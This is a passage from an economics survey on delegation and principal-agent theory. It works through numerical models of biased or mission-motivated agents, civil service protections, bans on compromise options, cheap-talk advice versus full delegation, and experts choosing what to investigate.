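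*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) treats monitoring as the capacity on which the whole arrangement depends. A legislature that can't tell how an agency is performing won't know when to revoke the agency's discretion.

The pollutant model gives a rough idea of what that power is worth. Suppose the tests cost 0.10 and the legislature chooses an agency that seems to have a bias of 0.129. With probability x, the agency's bias is really 0.5, and the legislature discovers this before the agency sets a limit. If the legislature has bound itself, it loses 0.25 when the bias is 0.5 and 0.017 when it is 0.129. If it hasn't, the agency doesn't run the tests whatever its bias, and the legislature loses 0.083. Binding itself is therefore better if x is below 2/7, or about 29%.

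The legislature could instead choose an agency that seems to have a bias of 0.178, which would run the tests without a promise. The legislature would lose 0.024 if it were right about the agency and 0.083 if the bias turned out to be 0.5. A binding promise to the closer agency is better than this option only if x is below about 4%. A principal should therefore be slow to give up control over an agent whose goals she doesn't know well.

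The principal would do best to bind herself except when the agent turns out to be badly biased. Under that rule, she would lose 0.017 with the agency she wanted and 0.083 with the one she didn't. Somebody else would have to decide whether the exception applies, because a principal who judges her own case can always find a reason to take the decision back. That person would also need proof of bias, which is hard to get.

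Rules that allow dismissal only for misconduct or poor work are a practical version of this compromise. Alexander and Holloway (2026), in *Fire At Will*, compare them with dismissal at will. In their model, an administration always wants to replace an official from the other party. If it can fire at will, he loses his job however well he does it, so he does no work. When the administration needs evidence of shirking to fire him, it has to monitor him, and he can protect his job by working.

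Suppose monitoring costs the administration 0.05 and catches a shirking official two times in three, and the administration can then replace him with a supporter worth an extra 0.3. In equilibrium, the official works 75% of the time. If a supporter were worth an extra 0.6, the official would work 87.5% of the time, because the administration would gain more from replacing him and so have more reason to monitor him.

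Dismissal at will works better with officials from the administration's own party. The administration keeps them if their projects succeed and replaces them if they fail, which motivates them and weeds out the less able. Alexander and Holloway conclude that protection is worth more in agencies whose staff mostly oppose the administration. However, the officials in their model don't care about policy or invest in expertise, so the model leaves out the loss from hold-up. Including that loss would strengthen the case for protecting officials whose work takes years to learn.

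Over a longer period, the power to replace people can also select better ones. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) study officials who either always work hard or work hard only when it helps them keep their jobs. When incentives are too weak to discipline the opportunists, principals eventually replace every opportunist they get and keep an official who always works. When incentives are stronger, everyone may work from the start, but there is also a bad outcome in which principals sometimes replace officials with good records because they expect them to start shirking, and opportunists do shirk because a good record no longer protects them. Kartik and colleagues warn that campaigns against entrenched bureaucrats could lead to this outcome.

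Protection similarly affects both how hard officials work and who joins. *Civil service reform, self‐selection, and bureaucratic performance* finds that stronger protections reduce the effort motivated officials must make to stand out from unmotivated ones. Each motivated official may then do less, but the protections can also attract motivated people to government, which performs better when they choose to work there.

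Xu (2026), in *The Economics of Civil Service Protections*, reviews studies of historical and recent reforms and finds that protections have generally improved public services.

The United States is now moving the other way for some of its officials. In February 2026, the federal government issued a final rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career posts that involve making or advising on policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), people in these posts have different notice and appeal rights from other civil servants when an agency suspends or removes them. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* (2026) reports that the change covers thousands of posts and quotes the rule's justification, that "policy resistance is a significant problem".

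The usual argument for revocability is that officials with their own agenda have too much protection. The rule still forbids political discrimination and retaliation against whistleblowers. But the government's personnel office, OPM (2026), says that the employing agencies will enforce these bans instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel. An official deciding whether to spend years on a specialism must then rely on the restraint of the people who may want to remove him.

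## Choosing a biased or mission-motivated agent to get more effort

In the pollutant model, a biased agency ran the tests because it disliked the limit that the legislature would otherwise set. This works only if the legislature can see whether the agency has run them. Often a principal can't see whether the agent did the work. For example, nobody else will know whether a judge read the whole file before giving a verdict.

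Economists have found other reasons to choose an agent unlike the principal. A small bias can reduce the principal's loss from penalizing ignorance. An agent who is less sure of the answer has more reason to look for it, and an agent who believes in the work will do it for less pay. These reasons justify different amounts of bias, from none to as much as the principal can find.

### Banning the safe choice

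In the pollutant model, banning middling limits made a perfect ally run the tests. In *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, Szalay (2005) applies a numerical example to a judge who agrees with the public about everything except how hard he should work. The judge can convict, acquit or choose a compromise. If he studies the evidence, it will point to guilt with probability 3/8, innocence with probability 3/8, and neither with probability 1/4. The judge and the public each lose nothing from the ideal verdict, 4 from a verdict one step away, and 16 from a verdict two steps away.

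- If the law allows the compromise, a judge who hasn't studied the evidence chooses it and loses 3 on average. Studying would reduce his loss to 0, so it is worth 3 to him.
- If the law bans the compromise, a judge who hasn't studied the evidence loses 7 on average. One who has studied it loses only 1, because he lacks a good verdict only when the evidence is inconclusive. Studying is now worth 6.

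If studying costs the judge between 3 and 6, the ban makes him do it, and the public's loss falls from 3 to 1. (If we count the judge's own losses and effort too, the ban is worthwhile only when studying costs less than 4.)

In Szalay's general model, studying can fail, and more effort makes success more likely. He proves that the best ban covers a range of options centred on the one an uninformed agent would choose. It never removes the extreme options, because an agent who can't act on evidence favouring them has less reason to look for it.

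The best ban can be small. It removes about 4.5% of the scale in one of Szalay's examples, where the right decision is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale and the principal compensates the agent for his effort. If the right decision instead lies at one of the two ends 99% of the time, the best ban removes about 17%. A ban helps most with a moderately motivated agent, since one who hardly cares won't respond enough to justify it and one who cares a lot doesn't need it.

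The principal must be able to see what the agent chose, but she doesn't need to see how hard he worked or whether he learned anything. Szalay thinks the principal can realistically commit to the ban in trial law, which nobody can rewrite for each case, and in firms with entrenched policies or a reputation to protect.

### Why a slightly biased agent is cheaper to punish

Banning the compromise also hurts the principal whenever an honest search fails. If the agent shares her goals, she would then want him to choose the compromise she has banned. Ball and Gao show that she can reduce this loss by choosing a slightly biased agent.

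Suppose the legislature in the pollutant model bans every limit within a distance h of 1/2. A perfect ally who fails to learn θ must then miss 1/2 by h, so the legislature's expected loss after a failure is 1/12 + h². Now replace him with an agency with bias b, and move the ban up by b so that it surrounds the agency's own uninformed favourite, 1/2 + b. The agency's gain from learning is the same as the ally's, so it works just as hard. But when it fails and takes the lower end of the gap, it misses 1/2 by only h − b. The legislature's loss is then

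1/12 + (h − b)².

When the agency succeeds, its bias costs the legislature b². A small bias therefore saves an amount roughly proportional to b after a failure and costs only b² after a success. If the agency succeeds with probability q, the best bias for a given ban is

b = (1 − q)h.

Under one of Ball and Gao's cost functions, the chance of failure is exp(−x/0.08), where x is the value of learning to the agent. The table compares a perfect ally with an agency whose bias is 0.036.

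| Agent | Banned limits | Chance of learning θ | Limit after a failure | Legislature's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ally | None | 65% | 0.5 | 0.0294 |
| Perfect ally | 0.38 to 0.62 | 70% | 0.38 or 0.62 | 0.0300 |
| Bias 0.036 | None | 65% | 0.536 | 0.0307 |
| Bias 0.036 | 0.416 to 0.656 | 70% | 0.416 | 0.0287 |

With the ally, this ban hurts the legislature more than the extra learning helps it. Bias also hurts the legislature if the agency has full discretion. The legislature gains only by combining a biased agency with the ban, and then only by about 2%.

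Ball and Gao prove a more general result for squared losses and any symmetric distribution of θ. Some small bias is better than none if making learning worth 1% more to an unbiased agent with full discretion would cut his chance of failure by more than 1%. Under the same condition, the principal would want to restrict even an unbiased agent. With the cost function above, the condition holds only if an unbiased agent with full discretion would succeed more than 63% of the time, so bias helps with agents who are already fairly diligent. If failures are common, the principal suffers the punishment too often for bias to help.

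The best bias in their example is at most about 0.045, less than a tenth of the range of bias over which an informed agent is at all useful. An ally who cared roughly 2% more than the legislature does would serve it as well as the biased agency in the table.

The legislature also has to know the bias quite precisely. Suppose it imposes the ban in the last row but the agency's bias is really 0.05. After a failure, the agency prefers 0.656 to 0.416, and the legislature's loss rises to about 0.036, more than it would lose with an unrestricted ally. A wider ban on the upper side would guard against this, but would also stop the agency from using some of what it learns.

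Ball and Gao also work out which decisions the principal should permit if she can't choose the agent's bias. They find three possible forms:

- **Hollow.** The principal leaves a gap around the agent's uninformed favourite and caps the highest decisions. In the uniform-quadratic model, this is best for every bias up to 1/4, whatever the cost of learning. The cap is looser than it would be for an informed agent, because the chance to choose high decisions is part of the reward for learning.
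- **Interval.** For a larger bias, she may simply set a cap between her own uninformed favourite and the agent's. The cap already keeps an ignorant agent from getting what he wants, so she doesn't need a gap.
- **High-point.** She permits an interval and one isolated decision that is higher than either party would ever want.

The last and strangest form adds one very high option to a cap. Suppose the right budget for a project lies between 0 and 100 million dollars, and the agency always wants 35 million more. The treasury permits any budget up to 50 million, or exactly 200 million. If the agency learns nothing, it takes 50 million. If it finds that the right budget is above 90 million, it takes 200 million, although both sides would prefer something lower. The small chance of getting 200 million gives the agency slightly more reason to investigate. Ball and Gao show that a set of this form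 can be best when learning takes so much effort that the agent nearly always fails, but it's hard to imagine a real treasury adopting it.

### An agent who is less sure of the answer

Ilinov and colleagues consider an agent who wants the same results as the principal but starts with different beliefs. For example, a president must appoint a minister to decide whether to break up a large technology company. The right decision is worth 1 to each and the wrong one is worth nothing. The president thinks there is a 70% chance that a break-up is right.

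Suppose first that the minister can learn the truth for certain, but the effort lowers his payoff by 0.4. A minister who shares the president's belief would be right 70% of the time without research, so learning is worth only 0.3 to him and he doesn't do it. Learning is worth 0.5 to a minister who thinks the chances are even, so he learns and always decides correctly. In this version, the most uncertain minister is always at least as good as any other.

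That conclusion changes if the minister can also choose what to look for. Ilinov and colleagues let him design any investigation, at a cost proportional to how much he expects it to reduce his uncertainty. We can measure this reduction in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty removed by learning the result of a fair coin toss. Suppose each bit costs half as much as a correct decision is worth. The last column of the table shows how often the minister will be right, calculated from the president's belief.

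| Minister's belief that a break-up is right | Information gathered (bits) | Correct if a break-up is right | Correct if it is wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 70% | 0.16 | 95% | 44% | 80% |
| 60% | 0.25 | 89% | 67% | 82% |
| 50% | 0.28 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 0.25 | 67% | 89% | 73% |
| 30% | 0.16 | 44% | 95% | 60% |

The minister at 50% gathers the most information, but he guards equally against both mistakes. The president thinks a break-up is probably right, so she cares more about avoiding the mistake of leaving the company alone. For her, the minister at 50% is exactly as good as one who shares her belief. She does best with a minister between the two, who gathers more information than the ally and still leans toward a break-up.

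If the president's belief is p, the best minister's belief is

√p / (√p + √(1 − p)).

For p = 0.7, this is about 0.60. The formula doesn't include the cost of information. Even if research is so expensive that this minister does none, the president should not replace him with a more uncertain minister who would do some, because the second minister's decisions would suit her less.

The president needs to know what each candidate believes, perhaps from his public statements. She doesn't have to see his research or find out later whether he was right. But she gains only if her own odds are about right. If the true chance that a break-up is right were 90%, the ally would be correct 90% of the time and the minister at 60% would be correct only 87% of the time.

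In this example, an ally who cared roughly 10% more about the decision would do as well as the best minister. If both cared twice as much, the ally would be correct 94.1% of the time and the less certain minister 94.6%, so the minister's advantage shrinks as motivation rises.

Banning an option, which helped in Szalay's model, never helps here. An uninformed minister would already make the choice most likely to be right, and there is no compromise option to ban. With two policies, the principal must therefore rely on whom she appoints or on payments. Ilinov and colleagues find that paying a minister for each correct decision is worthwhile only if his belief is far enough from the best one.

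### Agents who believe in the mission

Pay and belief in the work can also substitute for each other. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models an agent whose project either succeeds or fails. Success is worth P to the principal and gives the agent non-financial satisfaction worth A. The effort needed to succeed with probability e lowers his payoff by e²/2. The principal can't see his effort, but she can pay him a bonus for success.

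The agent chooses e equal to the bonus plus A. The principal therefore gets (P − bonus) × (bonus + A), before any fixed wage. When A is less than P and the agent has no attractive job elsewhere, her best bonus is

(P − A)/2,

and the chance of success is (P + A)/2. With P = 0.5, this gives:

| Agent's satisfaction A | Bonus | Chance of success | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.063 |
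| 0.2 | 0.15 | 35% | 0.123 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 45% | 0.203 |

The agent who gets the smallest bonus works hardest. If A is greater than P, the principal pays no bonus. Any of these agents would still work harder for a larger bonus, so bonuses don't discourage effort.

The argument so far supports choosing a motivated agent, but not a biased one. Besley and Ghatak's result on bias supports the ally principle. They assume that an agent gets more satisfaction from success in an organization whose mission he shares. A religious teacher, for instance, may care more about the success of a religious school. When employers compete for staff, each agent ends up with an employer of the same type, because any mismatched pair could do better by changing partners.

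A principal who can't find an agent with matching preferences can move the mission towards what the agent wants. Suppose curricula range from 0 (wholly secular) to 1 (strongly religious), and a school's founder wants 0 while her teacher wants 0.6. Under their favourite curricula, the founder values success at P = 0.5 and the teacher at A = 0.4, and each value falls by half the squared distance from that favourite. The founder's curriculum gives a 36% chance of success, while the best compromise, halfway between them at 0.3, gives 40.5%. With a teacher who shared her views, the founder could keep her preferred curriculum and have a 45% chance of success.

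Disagreement about the mission therefore never helps the principal, and a more committed ally is always better. The principal needs to know what candidates care about and, if she wants to pay a bonus, whether the project succeeded.

Relying on an agent's belief in the mission can make reform harder. Suppose a reform would raise P from 0.5 to 0.55 but lower A from 0.4 to 0.3. A firm whose staff worked only for money would adopt it, but here the principal would reject it because it would reduce her payoff from 0.203 to 0.181. Besley and Ghatak suggest this is one reason public agencies seem resistant to change. They also see a possible case for replacing officials when a new government changes the mission. However, their agents don't invest in lasting expertise, so the model leaves out the hold-up problem that job security is meant to solve.

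### Officials who favour their clients, or dislike them

Many officials make decisions about clients such as patients, visa applicants and suspects. In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), a draft of an article published in 2007, the economist Canice Prendergast asks whether these officials should sympathize with their clients. His answer depends on whether accurate decisions benefit the clients.

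A patient wants heart surgery only if he needs it, so a doctor who cares about him has a strong reason to get the diagnosis right. But a tax cheat wants to avoid an audit even more than an honest taxpayer does, so careful work by an inspector hurts taxpayers on balance. An inspector who sympathizes with taxpayers therefore has no reason to work carefully, while one who is hostile to them does.

The intermediate cases depend on who corrects mistakes. Suppose a visa is worth 10 to an applicant who deserves it and 8 to one who doesn't, and half of applicants deserve one. The officer judges 90% of cases correctly if she works hard, and applicants judge their own cases equally well. At the lowest investigation cost Prendergast allows, her superiors correct 45% of wrongful refusals but only 10% of wrongful grants, because refused applicants complain and nobody complains about wrongful grants.

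An applicant then loses 10 × 0.55 = 5.5 on average from a wrongful refusal and gains 8 × 0.90 = 7.2 from a wrongful grant. Applicants as a group gain from mistakes, so the principal should choose a hostile officer. If complaints revealed nothing, superiors would correct 10% of both mistakes. The average loss would be 9 and the average gain 7.2, so she should choose a sympathetic officer. Prendergast concludes that sympathy is more useful where clients can't easily recognize errors, as with many medical patients.

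In this model the principal wants the most extreme officer available, on one side or the other. This follows from the assumption, which many readers will doubt, that the principal sees whatever information the officer has found. The officer therefore can't act on her sympathy or hostility by recommending something the evidence doesn't support, and her bias affects only how hard she works. If a hostile officer could misreport what she found, the principal would have to weigh her extra effort against her unfair decisions.

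The candidates also differ only in how they feel about clients. An officer who cared directly about correct decisions would have a reason to work hard in all of these cases, and the principal wouldn't have to figure out which mistakes clients like.

If the principal can't observe how candidates feel, the wrong ones may apply. Prendergast finds that when feelings vary enough, the job attracts the people she most and least wants, while those in the middle stay away. For example, some people apply for immigration jobs to enforce the rules and others to soften them, and both will accept lower pay for the chance. Raising the wage can make matters worse by attracting people who care only about money.

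Prendergast supports his account with surveys in which social workers name helping clients as their main aim, and with studies that describe police officers as suspicious of the public. These findings fit his theory, but they also fit a simpler one in which each job changes the people who do it.

### Regulators who overvalue regulation

A bias can also directly raise the agent's stake in learning. Ball and Gao report that Ryan Bubb and Patrick Warren (2014) study such a bias in a model of delegated regulation. Stephenson's environmental agency can illustrate how such a bias could work. As before, the benefit of a rule lies between 0 and 100, the legislature puts its cost at 60, and a perfect ally won't do research that costs 10 because it is worth only 8 to him.

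Now suppose the agency agrees about the cost but gives benefits 10% more weight than the legislature does. It would adopt any rule with a benefit above about 54.5. Research is now worth 11.4 to the agency, so it does the research, and the legislature gains 7.85 on average. The agency adopts a few rules that the legislature would reject, but their benefits fall only slightly short of their cost, so the legislature loses little from them.

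An ally who gave both benefits and costs at least 25% more weight would also do the research, and the legislature would gain the full 8. The biased agency needs less extra weight because it puts all of it on the benefits, which the research investigates. The biased agency is therefore a good second choice if very committed allies are rare.

An agency that is too enthusiastic has no reason to investigate. If it gave benefits more than 80% extra weight, it would adopt the rule without research, and the legislature would lose 10 on average. The legislature therefore needs to know roughly how much the agency values benefits, but it doesn't have to observe the research. An agency with a bias between about 6% and 80% will do the research, and the best choice is near the bottom of that range.

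### When bias changes which evidence the agent seeks

In the models of Szalay, Ball and Gao, and Prendergast, the agent decides only how hard to look. The regulator above either learns the exact benefit or learns nothing. Under these assumptions, extra effort by a biased agent produces evidence that an unbiased person would also want. But real investigators also choose which witnesses to call and which studies to commission.

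In the earlier table, the minister who thinks a break-up has a 30% chance of being right gathers 0.16 bits of information, exactly as much as the president's ally, who puts the chance at 70%. Yet the president expects him to be correct only 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the ally and 70% if she ordered the break-up herself. In this example, any minister with a belief between 20% and about 37% does some research but still leaves her worse off than if she decided alone.

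This minister's research would be useless to the president even if she took back the final decision. He needs strong evidence before he will support a break-up, so he often recommends leaving the company alone even when a break-up is right. After such a recommendation, the president would still put the chance that a break-up is right at 58%, so she would order it whatever he recommended. With the minister at 70%, she would follow either recommendation.

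Because of the same problem, a taste for one decision can make an agent less accurate. Ilinov and colleagues prove that an agent who shares the principal's beliefs but likes one action for its own sake can make exactly the same choices as an agent whose beliefs favour that action. For example, a visa officer may want to decide correctly but also enjoy refusing people. If half of applicants deserve a visa, and her taste has the same effect as believing that an applicant is 70% likely to be undeserving, she correctly refuses 95% of the undeserving but grants visas to only 44% of the deserving. She is right 70% of the time, compared with 80% for an officer with no such taste. Prendergast's hostile officer, by contrast, was useful because she could respond to her hostility only by working harder.

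Caring more about being right reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. If the minister at 30% cared twice as much about the decision, he would be correct 89% of the time instead of 60%, while an equally committed ally would be correct 94%. His bias matters most when evidence is hard to gather and he stops looking early.

These results also bear on advisers who gather evidence to persuade the principal. Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik (2009) found that an adviser who disagrees with the principal may work harder to change her mind. Ilinov and colleagues suspect that if such an adviser could choose what to investigate, he would look for different evidence rather than more of it.

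## Asking for advice or handing over the decision

The minister in the last example could have sent the president a report and left the decision to her. Keeping the decision protects a principal from the agent's bias, but it also gives the agent a reason to slant what he reports.

Suppose the legislature in the pollutant model keeps the right to set the limit, and an agency that knows θ sends it a message. Economists call the message *cheap talk* if sending it doesn't itself lower the agency's payoff and the legislature can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such a message can convey.

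### Why biased advice is vague

Let the agency's bias be 0.1. If the legislature believed any figure the agency named, the agency would add 0.1 to the truth. The legislature would then subtract 0.1, the agency would add more, and exact figures would stop meaning anything. A cruder vocabulary can survive. Suppose the agency says only whether the pollutant is mild or dangerous:

1. If θ is below 0.3, the agency says "mild". The legislature's best guess is then 0.15, so it sets that limit.
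2. If θ is above 0.3, the agency says "dangerous", and the legislature sets 0.65.
3. If θ is exactly 0.3, the agency wants a limit of 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so both messages suit it equally well. Below 0.3 it prefers the lower limit and above 0.3 the higher one, so it has no reason to lie.

The legislature's expected loss is 0.3³/12 + 0.7³/12, or about 0.031. Sobel and Crawford prove that, under standard assumptions, equilibrium advice always has this form: the expert reveals only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof and supplied a correct one.)

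With N messages, the legislature loses 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. An equilibrium with N messages exists only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The table shows the most informative equilibrium at each bias. Less informative ones also exist, including one in which the legislature ignores everything the agency says.

| Bias b | Messages | Loss with advice | Loss with full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.0065 | 0.0004 |
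| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |

Once b reaches 1/4, the agency would say "dangerous" whatever it knew, so its advice is worthless.

### When the expert already knows the facts

Full delegation does best in every row. With two or more messages, the second term in the formula for advice is alone at least b², which is the legislature's entire loss from delegating. When b is between 0.25 and 0.289, advice conveys no information, but full delegation still beats acting alone.

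Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that this ranking is fairly general. A principal should hand the decision to a better-informed agent rather than ask for his advice, unless their conflict is too large relative to her uncertainty. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

Dessein finds that a principal should sometimes give the decision to an intermediary, who then listens to the expert. Suppose the agency's bias is 0.25, so that the legislature loses 0.0625 by delegating and learns nothing by asking. An official with a bias of 0.125 is close enough to the agency to get a two-message report from it, and letting him set the limit reduces the legislature's loss to 0.052. A perfect ally of the legislature would learn nothing useful from the agency, so the closest ally is not the best intermediary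 even when the expert can become informed without effort. The gain disappears when the conflict is milder, and if the agency's bias is 0.1, no intermediary improves on full delegation.

All this assumes that the legislature can bind itself not to overrule the agency. If it can't, the agency's decision is only a recommendation, and the agency will word it to influence the legislature's choice. With a bias of 0.1, the legislature's loss then rises from 0.010 to 0.031.

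### When the adviser has to pay for the facts

Now suppose the agency has to run costly tests to learn θ. If it is free to decide, it values them at 1/12, or about 0.083, as before. As an adviser with a bias of 0.1, it values them at only 0.0525, because a report with two possible messages leaves out much of what it learns. For any bias b between 1/12 and 1/4, the tests are worth 1/16 − b² to an adviser, so a more biased adviser has less reason to run them.

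If the legislature can't see whether the agency ran the tests, the value of the tests drops further, to 0.045 at a bias of 0.1, since an agency that hasn't run them can still say "dangerous". Costly learning therefore strengthens the case against advice here. But the calculation assumes tests that give an exact answer at a single price, and the ranking can change when the agency learns in smaller steps.

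In *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani, 2016), the expert chooses how many small trials to run. Each trial finds harm with probability θ and costs the same amount. After n trials, of which k found harm, the best estimate of θ is (k + 1)/(n + 2), and a principal who knows the results loses 1/(6(n + 2)) on average.

Neighbouring estimates lie 1/(n + 2) apart. An agency that exaggerates by one step moves the limit by that amount, so it will report honestly if its bias is no more than half a step:

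b ≤ 1/(2(n + 2)).

An agency with a bias of 0.1 that knew θ exactly could send only two useful messages. If it has instead run just three trials, it will honestly report any of the four possible results. The legislature then loses 0.033, only slightly more than the 0.031 it would lose with the fully informed agency.

The adviser may also run more trials than anyone else would. In the table below, the agency has a bias of 0.05 and each trial costs 0.009.

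| Arrangement | Trials | Legislature's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature runs the trials and decides | 2 | 0.060, including their cost |
| Agency runs the trials and decides | 2 | 0.044 |
| Agency advises, number of trials unseen | 3 | 0.033 |
| Agency advises, ignored unless it runs seven trials | 7 | 0.019 |

A party that decides for itself stops after two trials, because a third would improve the decision by only 0.0083. In the third row, the legislature expects three trials and reads every report accordingly, so the agency can only get a limit of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. These limits don't fit the results of two trials well. If the two trials have opposite results, for instance, the agency's best estimate is 0.5, but no report would produce that limit. The third trial is therefore worth 0.0100 to the agency, just enough to cover its cost.

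This resembles Szalay's ban on compromises, but here the limits are missing because of what the legislature expects the agency to know, not because of a ban. Argenziano and colleagues compare this to the fixed scales financial analysts use, such as the five grades from "strong sell" to "strong buy".

The effect can produce research that nobody would otherwise do. At a cost of 1/35 per trial, neither the legislature nor an agency free to make the decision itself would run a trial. An adviser with a bias of up to about 0.08 can have reason to run one, which would cut the legislature's loss by a third.

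In the last row, the legislature can count the trials and treats the agency's report as worthless unless the agency has run seven. Skipping them would raise the agency's payoff by 0.063, but the agency would then face a limit of 1/2, which would lower its payoff by slightly more. Argenziano and colleagues see a similar threat in American courts, where a judge can exclude expert testimony that doesn't rest on sufficient facts or data.

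The result doesn't depend entirely on the legislature's threat to ignore an agency that has run five careful trials, which may be hard to believe. Advice also has an equilibrium in which the agency runs the two trials it would choose for itself and reports them honestly. The legislature then loses 0.042, less than the 0.044 it loses by delegating, because it gets the same research without the bias.

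Even so, the comparison is somewhat unfair to delegation, because a legislature that can count the trials could also promise the agency full discretion after seven trials and set the limit at 1/2 otherwise. The agency would accept, and the legislature would lose 0.021. Most of the improvement over ordinary delegation therefore comes from the condition on the number of trials, whoever makes the final decision. Advice is slightly better at this bias and doesn't require the legislature to keep a promise. At a bias of 0.2, conditional delegation is slightly better, with a loss to the legislature of 0.052 compared with 0.053 under the best advice.

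The adviser's bias does not help the legislature in any of these cases, and the closest adviser is the best one, as the first version of the ally principle says. The legislature in the last row would also get seven trials from a perfect ally. In the third row, a perfect ally would value the third trial at 0.013 instead of 0.010.

The results depend on how the expert acquires information. Argenziano and colleagues contrast their trials with the model in Pei's *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015), where an expert can always buy a cruder version of any information for less. He then has no reason to buy detail that he would later withhold, so he reveals everything he knows. His bias still hurts the principal, because it leads him to learn less.

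### An adviser with someone to persuade

So far the legislature has had to take the agency's word. An adviser can often show evidence instead, such as a document, an experiment or a proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into cheap talk and models in which the agent can withhold evidence but can't lie about it.

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) uses a model of the second kind, in which the adviser wants exactly what the principal wants but starts with a different opinion about the facts. Suppose toxicologists and legislators both want the limit that best suits the pollutant, but the toxicologists expect it to be one unit stricter than the legislators do. Let v be the variance that each side attaches to its own guess, d the difference between the guesses, and k the weight that both would put on new evidence.

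Without evidence, the legislators follow their own guess, which the toxicologists think is wrong by d. With evidence, both sides revise their views and the disagreement shrinks to (1 − k)d. If everyone can see what the toxicologists find, evidence is worth

kv + (2k − k²)d²

to them. The first term is the value of knowing more, which a like-minded adviser would also enjoy. The second is the value of persuading the legislators. With v = 1, k = 1/2 and d = 1, the two terms are 0.5 and 0.75, so the dissenting adviser has two and a half times as much reason to look for evidence. The legislators don't expect him to win them over. They think the evidence will probably support their own view, but they still benefit when he looks for it.

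He may withhold what he finds, though. If the legislators think he finds evidence half the time, he hides any evidence pointing to a limit between about −2.3 and −0.3, measured from their initial guess, because it would make them choose a laxer limit than he wants. He can do this because they can't tell whether he is hiding something or has found nothing. He does disclose evidence pointing to a limit below −2.3, which convinces him that the limit should be much laxer.

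The legislators know this, so they lower the limit by about 0.15 when he reports nothing. Che and Kartik call this response prejudice, although it is rational. It gives the adviser another reason to look for evidence he can show, because it raises the value of finding some from 1.25 to more than 1.5.

Che and Kartik prove that a principal who can choose among advisers with many different opinions should never choose one who fully agrees with her. When their opinions differ only slightly, the adviser hides very little, and his extra effort to find evidence outweighs the loss of what he hides. But the best difference of opinion may be modest if she is unsure how competent he is. She might take surprising evidence as a sign that he made a mistake, and an adviser with very different views would expect this and not bother to look for evidence.

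Handing the agent the decision removes both motives. If the toxicologists can set the limit themselves, they follow their own guess when they find nothing, so evidence is worth only 0.5 to them. Che and Kartik call this complacency. It doesn't arise in Aghion and Tirole's model because nobody there acts without information, so an uninformed agent gains nothing from authority. Che and Kartik find that when both sides can investigate and everyone sees the results, the principal should keep the decision however much the two sides disagree.

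Conditional delegation, which would let the toxicologists set the limit only after producing evidence, would motivate them even more than advice does. When everyone can see the results, finding evidence would be worth 1.5 to them, compared with 1.25 if they were advisers. But the legislators would lose an extra 0.25 whenever the toxicologists succeeded. Conditional delegation is worthwhile for the legislators only if the extra incentive makes the toxicologists succeed much more often.

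A difference in goals is much less useful than a difference of opinion. An adviser who simply wants a stricter limit doesn't expect the evidence to bring the legislators closer to him. If everyone sees what he finds, his bias gives him no extra reason to look. If he can hide evidence, he will work harder to avoid their suspicion, but he will also hide more. In Che and Kartik's numerical example, a small bias of this kind makes the principal worse off, and she gains only when the bias exceeds about twice the standard deviation of the unknown state.

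Bias and opinion can also interact, since a bias b adds 2kbd to the value an adviser places on evidence. In the toxicologists' case, an adviser who wants a limit one unit stricter and expects the evidence to support a stricter limit values that evidence at 2.25. An adviser who wants a laxer limit but expects the evidence to support a stricter one values it at 0.25, half as much as a like-minded adviser does.

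Che and Kartik report a simple regression in which US Supreme Court majority opinions tend to be longer when more justices dissent. We would expect this if disagreement makes people argue harder, but the cases that divide the court may just be more complicated.

### An expert who chooses what to study

An expert may also decide which questions to investigate. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2018) models a decision-maker and an expert who agree that the status quo is best until they learn more. New information will usually change what each of them wants, but not in quite the same way. The expert can study the decision-maker's ideal action, his own, or some mixture, and all research is free. The decision-maker sees which questions he studies but not what he finds.

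Suppose the head of a firm consults an in-house analyst. Their ideal policy changes have a correlation of r, and each loses 1 on average if the status quo stays. If she delegates the decision, he learns his own ideal change and makes it, so she loses 2(1 − r) on average. If she asks for advice instead, she loses half as much, 1 − r, under the best choice of research.

For r = 0.8, her losses are as follows:

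| What the analyst learns | Who decides | Her loss |
|---|---|---|
| His own ideal only | Analyst | 0.40 |
| His own ideal only | Head of the firm, after advice | 0.47 |
| Her ideal exactly, his own vaguely | Head of the firm, after advice | 0.20 |

The first two rows follow Dessein's pattern, in which authority beats advice when the expert's knowledge is fixed and the conflict is moderate. In the third row, the expert changes what he studies because he expects to give advice. If he had studied only his own ideal, the principal would have discounted his recommendations, he would have exaggerated them, and much of the information would have been lost. Studying her ideal closely and his own only roughly ensures that his recommendation is also her best guess at what she wants, so she can follow it exactly.

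This works only if discounted advice is bad enough for him to want to avoid it. The figures in the table assume a Laplace distribution, which makes large changes more likely than a normal distribution does. With this distribution, he is indifferent between the last two rows, and Deimen and Szalay assume that he chooses the one she prefers. If extreme disagreements are more likely still, he strictly prefers the third row. If possible changes are spread evenly over a limited range, at least 75% of his information reaches her whatever he studies, so he studies his own ideal. With r = 0.8, she would then lose 0.40 from asking for advice, the same as from delegating.

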